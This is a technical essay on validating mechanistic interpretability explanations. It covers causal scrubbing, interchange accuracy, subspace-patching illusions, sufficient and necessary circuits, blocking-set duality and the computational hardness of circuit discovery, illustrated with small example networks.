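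In the example, with a dataset of equal numbers of target and corrupted prompts, scrubbing leaves every answer unchanged under the hypothesis that the pair {P, Q} records whether the target is present and K is irrelevant. If the hypothesis includes only P, the procedure resamples Q too. Q then outputs 1 on half of the runs with a corrupted prompt, and the network wrongly answers "yes" on those runs, so accuracy falls to 75%. These errors occur when P = 0 and Q = 1, the same combination that lowered P's interchange accuracy.

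Geiger and colleagues classify scrubbing as a test of whether a circuit is sufficient. A hypothesis would score no worse for including an unnecessary component such as K. An explanation identical to the network itself would pass perfectly, because it allows only replacements that change nothing.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. Two hypotheses about where some of the heads get their information scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed hypothesis combining them scored 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% of performance, and a revised one with more routes for information recovered 86%.

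A high score can still be misleading. If two features always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well if it omits components that work against the behaviour, as the simplified indirect-object circuit did. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the score most.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented that the low scores were part of the reason the team gave up interpretability research, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models for modular arithmetic had scored quite well on the same test.

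### Axioms for the intermediate steps

Scrubbing and interchange accuracy test an explanation against the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that an explanation could pass while getting the intermediate steps wrong. They divide the network into stages, such as layers, and the explanation into the same number of stages. A function α maps the network's activations to features, and a function γ maps features to activations. Each of four axioms must hold at every stage i for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

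| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The first i stages of the explanation give the features that α reads from the network after stage i |
| Component equivalence | Stage i of the explanation turns the features read before that stage into the features read after it |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer stays the same when the explanation replaces its first i stages |
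| Component replaceability | The network's answer stays the same when the explanation replaces stage i alone |

A "component" here is a stage. The prefix axioms are needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain can be wrong on up to half of them. Palumbo and colleagues note that an influential earlier analysis of a network for modular addition gave evidence similar to what the component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

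The replaceability axioms test a form of sufficiency. γ builds activations from the listed features alone, so the rest of the network must work without any other information about the input. None of the four axioms tests necessity, because an explanation that also tracked an irrelevant feature could satisfy all of them. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary for a valid interpretation but possibly not sufficient.

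The axioms are also less specific than interchange accuracy about which components carry information. In the example network, suppose α reads only P, and γ turns "target present" into P = Q = K = 1 and "target absent" into P = Q = 0 and K = 1. All four axioms hold without error, although P alone had an interchange accuracy of 75%. Reading P is enough for α because P always matches Q on ordinary runs, and γ sets Q correctly regardless of which components α reads. The axioms therefore establish that the stage passes on whether the target is present, but not which components carry that information.

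### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

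They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would fit. One algorithm combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both fit the same network with 100% interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 ways. A perfect score therefore didn't show which algorithm the network follows or which neurons carry its variables.

Some of this variety is harmless. The one-variable and two-variable algorithms for P and Q both fit the example network, but they don't conflict, since merging T₁ and T₂ gives T. The XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile because their intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. That seems reasonable for claims of sufficiency, but it doesn't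 support claims of necessity. A neuron in one perfect circuit may be missing from another, so being in the first doesn't show that the network needs it.

XOR is a tiny task, but the available evidence suggests that the problem is worse in larger networks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) varied the design of small networks trained on logical tasks and found that larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

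In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) estimate whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it, so they don't have to choose among explanations. Their method creates variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then checks whether internal representations differ more between the models than between variants of one model. A score near 1 means that the representations don't distinguish the models. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, compared with 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But the method requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, so it relies on the kind of claim about unnecessary components that ablation is supposed to establish.

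### Maps that can fit anything

The alignments so far match variables to sets of neurons, but trained networks often spread one variable over many neurons that also represent other things. The variable may then be encoded along a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions by using gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations. It exchanges some of the rotated coordinates between base and source, then rotates back. An earlier study by Geiger and others used this method to find the variables of the shape algorithm in a trained network whose weights gave no insight.

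Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can produce every answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
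- The network solves the task.

The result holds because, under these conditions, a complicated enough map can do the computation that the alignment attributes to the network. The layer's activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the value that any variable of the algorithm should have, whether or not the network ever calculates it. The layer can also produce every answer, so the map can turn a changed value into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

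In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used flexible non-linear maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task in Pythia models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with fully trained models too small to do the task. With linear maps, interchange accuracy came close to 100% only after training and roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

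*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But people usually want an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs, and an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect that it will. The paper suggests restricting the maps to forms of representation that the network uses, which may differ between kinds of system.

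Results from Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. Testing on new names is a better safeguard than assuming linearity, because it can reveal a bad map of any kind. But the maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, so the researcher still has to decide how different the test inputs should be.

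### Illusions in small subspaces

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace (a small set of directions) can change the output as if a feature had changed, when the patch has instead activated a normally dormant pathway.

Adding two neurons to the example network reproduces the illusion. D outputs 1 on target prompts and 0 on corrupted prompts but connects to nothing. E outputs 0 on every prompt, and the network adds 2E to its sum, which becomes max(P, Q) + K + 2E. Neither neuron affects the answer when nothing is patched. Suppose we patch along the diagonal direction between D and E, which changes both neurons by the same amount. Copying the value along this direction from a target prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt moves (D, E) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The sum rises from 1 to 2, and the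 answer becomes "yes". Copying from a corrupted prompt into a run on a target prompt moves (D, E) from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the sum falls from 2 to 1.

The diagonal direction therefore has an interchange accuracy of 100%. It also counts as necessary to maintain the "yes" under the definition of noising, and sufficient to restore it under the definition of denoising. Yet copying the full values of D and E doesn't change the answer, because E stays at 0. Deleting both neurons also leaves every ordinary answer the same. The patch works by using D's information to switch on E, a connection that the network doesn't have.

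Makelov and colleagues conclude that subspace patching needs further evidence, not that it is useless. A 2024 reply led by Zhengxuan Wu argued that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. On this view, a patch that acts partly along such a direction isn't automatically an illusion.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to directions that are active on ordinary runs. They searched pythia-1b for a feature that makes the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, which is not a rule of English. Using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found one with a strong effect. The map had linked a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to another that controls the verb.

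Their other case is more worrying because the feature is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it could store a variable for carrying the one. Copying "no carry" from another sum should then change the answer from 91 to 81, and Sutter and colleagues found a direction that does this. But they could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, so its link to 10 isn't special. The feature was also barely necessary for producing the answer, even though it was sufficient to control it. When they ablated the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random subspaces of the same size.

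The ablation gives information that interchange accuracy doesn't, and it would expose D and E too. It isn't conclusive on its own, because the network would also keep working without a genuine feature that has a backup, as it does without P.

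## How do logic-based definitions handle alternative circuits?

Logic-based definitions deal with backups by listing every set of components that is enough to produce a behaviour and every set whose loss would stop it. A backup then appears as another entry in a list instead of hiding the component it replaces. Researchers first developed these definitions to explain decisions in terms of input features, and later applied them to circuits.

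### Reasons behind a decision

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) illustrates the idea with a college admissions classifier. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of high grades, work experience or a previous application. One applicant, Greg, passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but lacks high grades.

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's features, none of them superfluous, that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Greg's decision has two: {exam, work experience} and {exam, previous application}. Darwiche and Hirth combine all the sufficient reasons into one formula, the complete reason, which for Greg is "exam and (work experience or previous application)". The example network's condition for answering "yes" on a target prompt has the same form under zero ablation, K and (P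 or Q).

Darwiche and Hirth call a feature necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. For Greg, only the exam is necessary. Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing only one necessary feature always reverses the decision, but changing several together may not. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" exactly when Z is true and X and Y have the same value. If all three are true, the only sufficient reason contains all three, so each is necessary. But if X and Y both become false, the answer stays "yes", although the sufficient reason changes.

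Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, study the opposite question of what would have to change. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to reverse the decision while the rest stay the same. Greg also has two of these: {exam} and {work experience, previous application}. Losing only his work experience would not reverse the decision, because he has applied before.

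Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each list determines the other. The sufficient reasons, which they call abductive explanations, are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. A minimal hitting set for Greg's two contrastive explanations contains the exam and one of the other two features, which gives his two sufficient reasons. The proof relies on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), this duality is instrumental in listing all the explanations of either kind.

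It can also reveal a missing explanation, as in an example from Ignatiev and colleagues. A classifier predicts that a user will read an item if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For an item with all three features, they give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. If that were right, changing the thread alone could reverse the prediction, but it can't because the author is known. The contrastive explanations are {short} and {new thread, known author}, so {short, known author} must be a second abductive explanation.

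The meaning of "necessary" has changed within this small literature. Darwiche and Hirth say that a decision has a "necessary reason" only if it has a single sufficient reason, which is then also the necessary one. The decision about Greg therefore has no necessary reason. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use the same phrase for contrastive explanations, so by their definition the decision about Greg has two.

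Darwiche and Ji also show that violating a necessary reason doesn't always reverse the decision when a feature has more than two values. In their example, a classifier rejects an applicant who has a low test score and a medium grade average and who failed both the essay and the interview. One necessary reason is {medium grade average, failed essay}. Passing the essay would reverse the rejection if the grade average also became high, but not if it became low. The definition guarantees only that some change to those features reverses the decision. Whether a particular change does so depends on the new values, just as the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value.

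### The same ideas applied to neurons

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a family of properties for sets of neurons in an MLP, mainly to study how hard these properties are to compute. M(x) is the network's output on input x, and C(x) is its output when only the neurons in a set C remain, which amounts to zero-ablating the others.

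| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | C(x) = M(x) |
| Circuit ablation | Removing C from the network changes the output on x |
| Circuit clamping | Fixing every neuron in C at a chosen value changes the output on x |
| Circuit patching | Giving C its activations from input y, and all other neurons theirs from x, produces M(y) for every x in a given set |
| Necessary circuit | The set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit |
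| Circuit robustness | Removing any k or fewer neurons from a given group H leaves the output on x unchanged |

A sufficient reason must work for every value of the other features, but a sufficient circuit only has to work when the other neurons are silent. Patching also uses particular activations. In the example network, {P} passes the patching test if y is a target prompt and x is a corrupted one, because P and K each contribute 1 and the answer is "yes". Unlike ordinary denoising, this definition also fixes the rest of the network at its values on x.

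Circuit robustness measures redundancy directly. On a target prompt, the example network is robust for the group {P, Q} when k is 1, because it can lose either detector, but not when k is 2. If the group also includes K, the network is not robust even when k is 1. To count a behaviour's backups, a researcher could raise k until the test fails, provided the group contains those backups.

Each property has a local version, which concerns one input or a finite set of known inputs, and a global version, which concerns every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues connect this distinction to cases in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but not on other inputs. Extending the range of inputs makes sufficiency harder to achieve but necessity easier. A circuit that is sufficient on all inputs is sufficient on each one, so there are at most as many global sufficient circuits as there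 are local ones for any input. A necessary circuit must share components with every sufficient circuit, and the global version leaves fewer of them.

The example network illustrates this if its only possible inputs are target and corrupted prompts. On a corrupted prompt, even the empty circuit gives the correct "no", because its sum is 0. No set can share a member with the empty circuit, so nothing is locally necessary for that answer. But the smallest circuits that work on both kinds of prompt are {P, K} and {Q, K}, which both contain K, so K is globally necessary.

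### Shared components or a blocking set?

Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit in two ways that don't match. In a figure caption, it consists of the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. In the formal problem, it is any set of neurons, up to a given size, that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit.

Under zero ablation, {P, K} and {Q, K} have only K in common, so only {K} fits the caption. {K} also meets the formal definition, but so does {P, Q}, because every sufficient circuit contains at least one of the two detectors, even though neither detector is in both {P, K} and {Q, K}. Larger sets such as {P, Q, K} also qualify, although they contain surplus members.

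Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a set a blocking set if every circuit fails the faithfulness test when the set's members are removed from it. This is equivalent to the formal definition of a necessary circuit. A blocking set must contain at least one member of every sufficient circuit, because removing the set would leave any other sufficient circuit intact. Conversely, if a set overlaps every sufficient circuit, no circuit that remains after its removal can be sufficient.

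The next table shows both descriptions applied to the example network. Each circuit must give the right answer on both target and corrupted prompts. For mean ablation, half of the prompts in the dataset are target prompts.

| Ablation | Minimal sufficient circuits | Components they all share | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | {P, K} and {Q, K} | K | {K} and {P, Q} |
| Mean | {P, Q} | P and Q | {P} and {Q} |
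| Resample | {P} and {Q} | None | {P, Q} |

The last row shows why the difference matters. Adolfi and colleagues write that intervening on a necessary circuit is certain to have an effect even when there is a lot of redundancy. This is true of a blocking set, because every sufficient circuit includes at least one of its members, so the rest of the network can't be sufficient. It can fail for the set of components shared by all sufficient circuits, because that set can be empty. Under resample ablation, the caption's description gives the empty set, and ablating nothing has no effect, whereas ablating P and Q together changes the answer to "no".

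A single component is a blocking set exactly when every sufficient circuit contains it, or equivalently, when every minimal sufficient circuit does. The caption's description covers only these shared components, so it leaves out minimal blocking sets with more than one member. For a behaviour that requires (A₁ OR A₂) AND (B₁ OR B₂), it covers nothing, even though the minimal blocking sets are {A₁, A₂} and {B₁, B₂}.

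Darwiche and his co-authors drew the same distinction for features. The exam is a necessary feature for Greg because all his sufficient reasons include it. The set {work experience, previous application} is a necessary reason in the sense of Darwiche and Ji because each of his sufficient reasons includes at least one of its members. Calling both "necessary" is harmless as long as the writer specifies whether a claim is about each member or about the set.

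### Four grades of minimality

Any list of sufficient circuits will be full of padding unless it excludes circuits with surplus parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways of doing so. They illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two equal nodes cancel out, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output always equals x₂. A circuit passes the test if the XOR of its own nodes equals x₂ on all four possible inputs.

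| Grade | Requirement for a circuit that passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes it fail | {v₁, v₆} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it fail | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components passes | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₆} fails without v₁ but still works without v₆, so it meets only the weakest grade of minimality. Adolfi and colleagues introduced this grade because finding such a circuit is much easier than finding a minimal one. The grade guarantees only one known component whose removal breaks the circuit, and it allows any number of unnecessary components.

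Removing any single node from {v₁, v₂, v₃} changes the output. Without v₂, for example, it becomes x₂ XOR x₁. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, leaving {v₁}, so the circuit is locally minimal even though it contains two unnecessary nodes. The circuit that Niels and Iván built from a working component and two cancelling constants has the same defect. Local minimality is still stricter than Wang and colleagues' criterion, under which a component with a backup can qualify once the backup is removed.

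The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂, which equals x₂. Neither node can do this alone, so the circuit has no surplus parts, but it is twice as large as the alternative circuit {v₁}. A circuit can therefore have no surplus parts without being the smallest explanation.

Hadad and colleagues use a different example for the weakest grade, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, and mistakenly state that v₁ is its only essential component. Removing v₂ changes the output to x₁ XOR x₂, and removing v₄ changes it to x₁, so every node is a breaking point and the circuit is locally minimal. Single removals are misleading here because components cancel, which makes each of the five nodes look indispensable even though the circuit could shrink to one node.

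Subset-minimality is the most useful grade of minimality for claims about alternative circuits. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁} and the four pairs with one node from {v₂, v₃} and one from {v₄, v₅}. Cardinal minimality would keep only {v₁} and omit the other four ways to compute the answer.

### When adding components can't hurt

In the XOR network, adding a component to a circuit that passes the faithfulness test can make it fail. {v₁} passes, {v₁, v₂} fails, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes again. A faithfulness test is monotone if this never happens, meaning that whenever a circuit C passes, every circuit C′ that contains C also passes.

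Under a monotone test, local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. If a circuit contains a smaller circuit that passes, then removing any one component outside the smaller circuit leaves the smaller circuit intact, so the result also passes. Therefore, if no single removal leaves a circuit that passes, no group removal does either, and an experimenter can check for surplus parts one at a time. Minimal circuits may still differ in size. In Darwiche and Ji's example, the rejected college applicant has one sufficient reason with two members and another with three, and both are minimal.

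The test for sufficient reasons is always monotone, meaning that a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more features are fixed. Each added feature leaves fewer combinations of the remaining features to check. A sufficient circuit, however, can stop being sufficient when a unit is added, if the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit with one set of values. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, three units output ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x, where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first and adds the third, so the total is x. Under zero ablation, with inputs from 0 to 1, the third unit alone gives the correct output x, but adding the first unit raises the output to 2x.

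Real circuits can behave the same way. Wang and colleagues' simplified indirect-object circuit came closer to the network's logit difference than their full circuit did. A test with a tolerance between the two circuits' differences from the network would therefore pass the smaller circuit and fail the larger one.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone under the following conditions:

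- The circuit must match the network, within a fixed tolerance, on every input in some domain.
- It must do so for every replacement that the other components could take from a second domain, which contains the first.
- Any mixture of activations from different inputs in the second domain must also be available as a replacement.

The idea behind the proof is that enlarging a circuit creates no new cases to test. Suppose a circuit passes, and we add a component to it. The new component now computes its own value instead of receiving a replacement. If the replacements for the smaller circuit already included that value, in combination with all the others, then the smaller circuit has passed a run with exactly the same activations, so the larger circuit must pass too.

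Hadad and colleagues require every mixture to be a set of activations that some input in the domain produces. Strictly, a layered network meets this condition only if its later layers never vary. The first layer's activations determine the second's, so no input combines the first layer from one prompt with a different second layer from another. A researcher could instead allow all mixtures as replacements, whether or not any input produces them, as long as the replacements include every value that a component can compute during the test. That would ensure monotonicity, but the circuit would have to keep working in many off-distribution runs.

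A test can also be monotone without meeting these conditions. All three ablation tests in the table for P, Q and K are monotone, since every circuit that contains one of the listed minimal circuits also passes. One can check this by trying all eight subsets of the components.

### From blocking sets to sufficient circuits

Ignatiev and colleagues proved a duality for features, and a similar one holds for circuits. The minimal sufficient circuits are the minimal hitting sets of the blocking sets.

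1. Every sufficient circuit hits every blocking set. This follows from the definition of a blocking set.
2. Every set H that hits all the blocking sets contains a sufficient circuit. Suppose it didn't. Every sufficient circuit would then have at least one member outside H, so the complement of H would be a blocking set. But H shares no member with its own complement, so it would fail to hit that blocking set, which is a contradiction.

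The hitting sets of the blocking sets are therefore exactly the sets that contain a sufficient circuit, and the minimal hitting sets are the minimal sufficient circuits. The reverse holds by definition, since a blocking set is a hitting set of the sufficient circuits.

In the example network under zero ablation, the minimal blocking sets are {K} and {P, Q}. A set that hits both must contain K and at least one of P and Q, so the minimal hitting sets are {P, K} and {Q, K}. These are the minimal sufficient circuits. Conversely, a set hits both of these circuits if it contains K or contains both P and Q, so the circuits' minimal hitting sets are the blocking sets {K} and {P, Q}.

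Hadad and colleagues state the theorem for monotone tests and for the smallest sets by size. The proof above covers minimal sets of any size and doesn't use monotonicity. Monotonicity is useful in practice because, as they prove in a separate lemma, a set is a blocking set under a monotone test exactly when removing it from the full network makes the network fail.

Half of this lemma holds for any test, since the network without a blocking set can't be a sufficient circuit. For the other half, suppose that removing a set B breaks the network but some sufficient circuit contains no member of B. That circuit lies within the network without B, so by monotonicity the network without B would pass too, which contradicts the assumption. An experimenter can therefore find blocking sets by ablating parts of the full network, without knowing any of the sufficient circuits.

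Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full XOR network changes the output, so an experimenter might mistakenly record each one as a blocking set by itself. The only minimal set that hits all five recorded sets is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. This circuit passes the test, but it is five times as large as {v₁}. The actual minimal blocking sets are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}. Their minimal hitting sets are {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅, which is the correct list of minimal circuits.

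For the same reason, the drop in accuracy when researchers removed each of the 75 Pythia circuits doesn't show that the circuit is a blocking set unless the test is monotone.

The duality also implies that the two lists involve the same components. If a component is dropped from a minimal blocking set, the remaining set no longer blocks, so some minimal sufficient circuit must contain that component and no other member of the set. Every member of a minimal blocking set therefore belongs to at least one minimal sufficient circuit, and the same argument works in reverse. A component such as v₆ that appears in neither list has no role by these definitions. P and Q each appear in both lists, even though the network still works without either one alone.

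The lists of minimal sufficient circuits and minimal blocking sets don't record which alternative the network used on a particular run. If we replace Q with the silent backup R, which switches on only when P outputs 0, the minimal sufficient circuits under zero ablation are {P, K} and {R, K}, and the minimal blocking sets are {K} and {P, R}. Both lists are the same as before, except that R replaces Q. Halpern's modified definition distinguishes the two networks because, under it, P is a cause by itself only when the backup is silent.

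## How hard is it to find such components, and what can be proved?

Trying every subset of components answers every question about P, Q and K, but real networks have too many subsets to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, if a standard conjecture of complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every MLP.

### Classes of hard problems

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than nᶜ, where c is a constant and n is the size of the input, such as the number of neurons.

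The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Does this network have a sufficient circuit of at most 50 neurons for input x?" is in NP, because a computer can run a proposed circuit on x and compare its output with the network's. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Problems in coNP are those whose "no" answers can be checked in polynomial time. For example, one set of neurons whose removal changes the output disproves a claim of robustness.

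Finding a circuit that works on every possible input seems harder still. Even a correct circuit is hard to confirm, because 50 yes-or-no inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Theorists believe the hardest of them are outside NP.

A hard problem can still be manageable if the running time grows steeply only with some quantity k that stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c doesn't depend on k. With n = 10,000 neurons and k = 5, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏn² steps needs about 3 billion, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10²⁰. W[1]-hard problems are not FPT if another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], is true. The standard example is the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains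 k points that are all connected to one another.

### How a network can encode a clique problem

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small sufficient circuits is hard by turning any clique problem into a network with four layers:

- One input neuron, which is on.
- One neuron for each point of the graph, which copies the input.
- One neuron for each line of the graph, which outputs 1 only if the neurons for both of its endpoints are active.
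- One output neuron, which answers "yes" if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons are active. That is the number of lines among k points that are all connected.

The graph contains a clique of k points exactly when this network has a sufficient circuit of at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. For k = 3, the limit is eight. The circuit needs the input, the output and three line neurons, which leaves room for three point neurons. Three lines that touch only three points form a triangle, so the circuit exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. The same argument works for any k. Since finding cliques is NP-hard, finding small sufficient circuits is NP-hard too.

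This network always has four layers, and the size of the requested circuit depends only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even for small circuits in shallow networks.

The construction also shows that the smallest circuit can be hard to find even when the test of faithfulness is monotone. The test is monotone here because all the connections have positive weights, so adding neurons to a circuit can never turn its "yes" into a "no". In such a network, it is easy to find a circuit with no surplus parts by removing neurons one at a time until no more can be removed without changing the answer, but that circuit may not be the smallest.

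### Results for the other properties

Adolfi and colleagues analysed many variants of these problems, both for known inputs (local) and for every possible input (global). All but the last two rows limit the number of neurons in the set.

| Problem | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a set whose ablation or clamping changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
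| Find a set that passes the patching test | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit (a blocking set) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether a group of neurons is robust | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | At least as hard as NP | At least as hard as NP |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

The gap between the columns helps explain why it is so costly to find a circuit that works on every possible input.

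Adolfi and colleagues place both the local and global versions of the necessary-circuit problem in Σ₂ᵖ, but the global version may belong higher. That version requires deciding whether there is a set such that every circuit either overlaps it or fails on some input, and the input adds a third alternating quantifier to those over sets and circuits. If the test is monotone, the local version is in NP, because ablating a proposed set from the full network once shows whether it blocks every sufficient circuit.

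Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. For sufficient and necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set. They also rule out efficient algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, even if smaller percentages take more computing time. Neither result excludes an efficient algorithm that guarantees a circuit at most, for example, twice the smallest size. Under similar assumptions, allowing a small chance of error doesn't help either.

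Robustness is the most encouraging case, because the local problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k, the size of the group under test. A researcher who suspects that ten neurons back one another up needs at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ablations per input, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues write that the global problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in k, but their summary table supports this only when the number of input neurons is small too.

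These are all worst-case results, so they don't show that circuits are hard to find in any particular trained network. SAT solvers often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and researchers can translate the local circuit problems into a form these programs accept. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Redundancy could help, because a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit when there are many, but it would then be harder to say which one explains the behaviour.

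### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because they need only one component whose removal is known to break them. The algorithm puts the *n* components in any order and tracks two numbers, *low* and *high*. Removing the first *low* components leaves a circuit that passes the test, and removing the first *high* components leaves one that fails. At the start, *low* is 0 because the full network passes, and *high* is *n* because the empty circuit fails.

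Each step removes the first *m* components, where *m* is the midpoint between *low* and *high*, and tests the remaining circuit. If it passes, *low* moves up to *m*, and if it fails, *high* moves down to *m*. When *low* and *high* differ by 1, the circuit without the first *low* components passes, and removing the next component makes it fail. The search always finds such a point, even if the test isn't monotone, and takes eight tests for GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads.

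Suppose we zero-ablate the example network on a target prompt and order the components P, Q, K. Removing P leaves "yes", and removing P and Q gives "no". The search returns {Q, K}, with Q as the breaking point. If the order is K, P, Q, the first test removes K and gives "no", so the search stops and returns the whole network, with K as the breaking point. That result is also quasi-minimal, although only one of P and Q is needed.

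### What greedy searches find

A greedy search tests components one at a time and discards each one that the circuit still works without. Hadad and colleagues worked out what different searches guarantee.

| Search | Number of tests | Guarantee with any test | Guarantee with a monotone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way | Subset-minimal |
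| Repeated greedy passes | Up to about n² | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal |
| Hitting sets | Can grow exponentially | Sufficient, if it returns a circuit | Smallest possible |

One greedy pass over the XOR network from the previous section discards only v₆, although v₁ alone computes the answer.

Adolfi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to ACDC, a greedy search over connections. It runs in polynomial time, so they think it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard and probably finds quasi-minimal circuits instead. This would explain why its circuits often contain surplus parts and vary with the settings.

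The conclusion is plausible, but the hardness results don't fully support it. They concern minimal circuits below a given size, and ACDC doesn't limit circuit size. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a minimal circuit of any size as an open problem. If the test is monotone, one greedy pass finds such a circuit. Surplus parts in ACDC's circuits are therefore better evidence that the test isn't monotone than that the problem is intractable.

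The hitting-set search relies on the duality between sufficient circuits and blocking sets. For the example network under zero ablation, it goes as follows:

1. Ablate each component of the full network alone. Only removing K changes "yes" to "no", so {K} is a blocking set.
2. Find the smallest set that hits every known blocking set. This is {K}, which fails the test because the sum is only 1.
3. Ablate the pairs that don't contain a known blocking set. The only one is {P, Q}, and removing it also gives "no".
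4. Find the smallest hitting set again. It can be {P, K} or {Q, K}, and either one passes.

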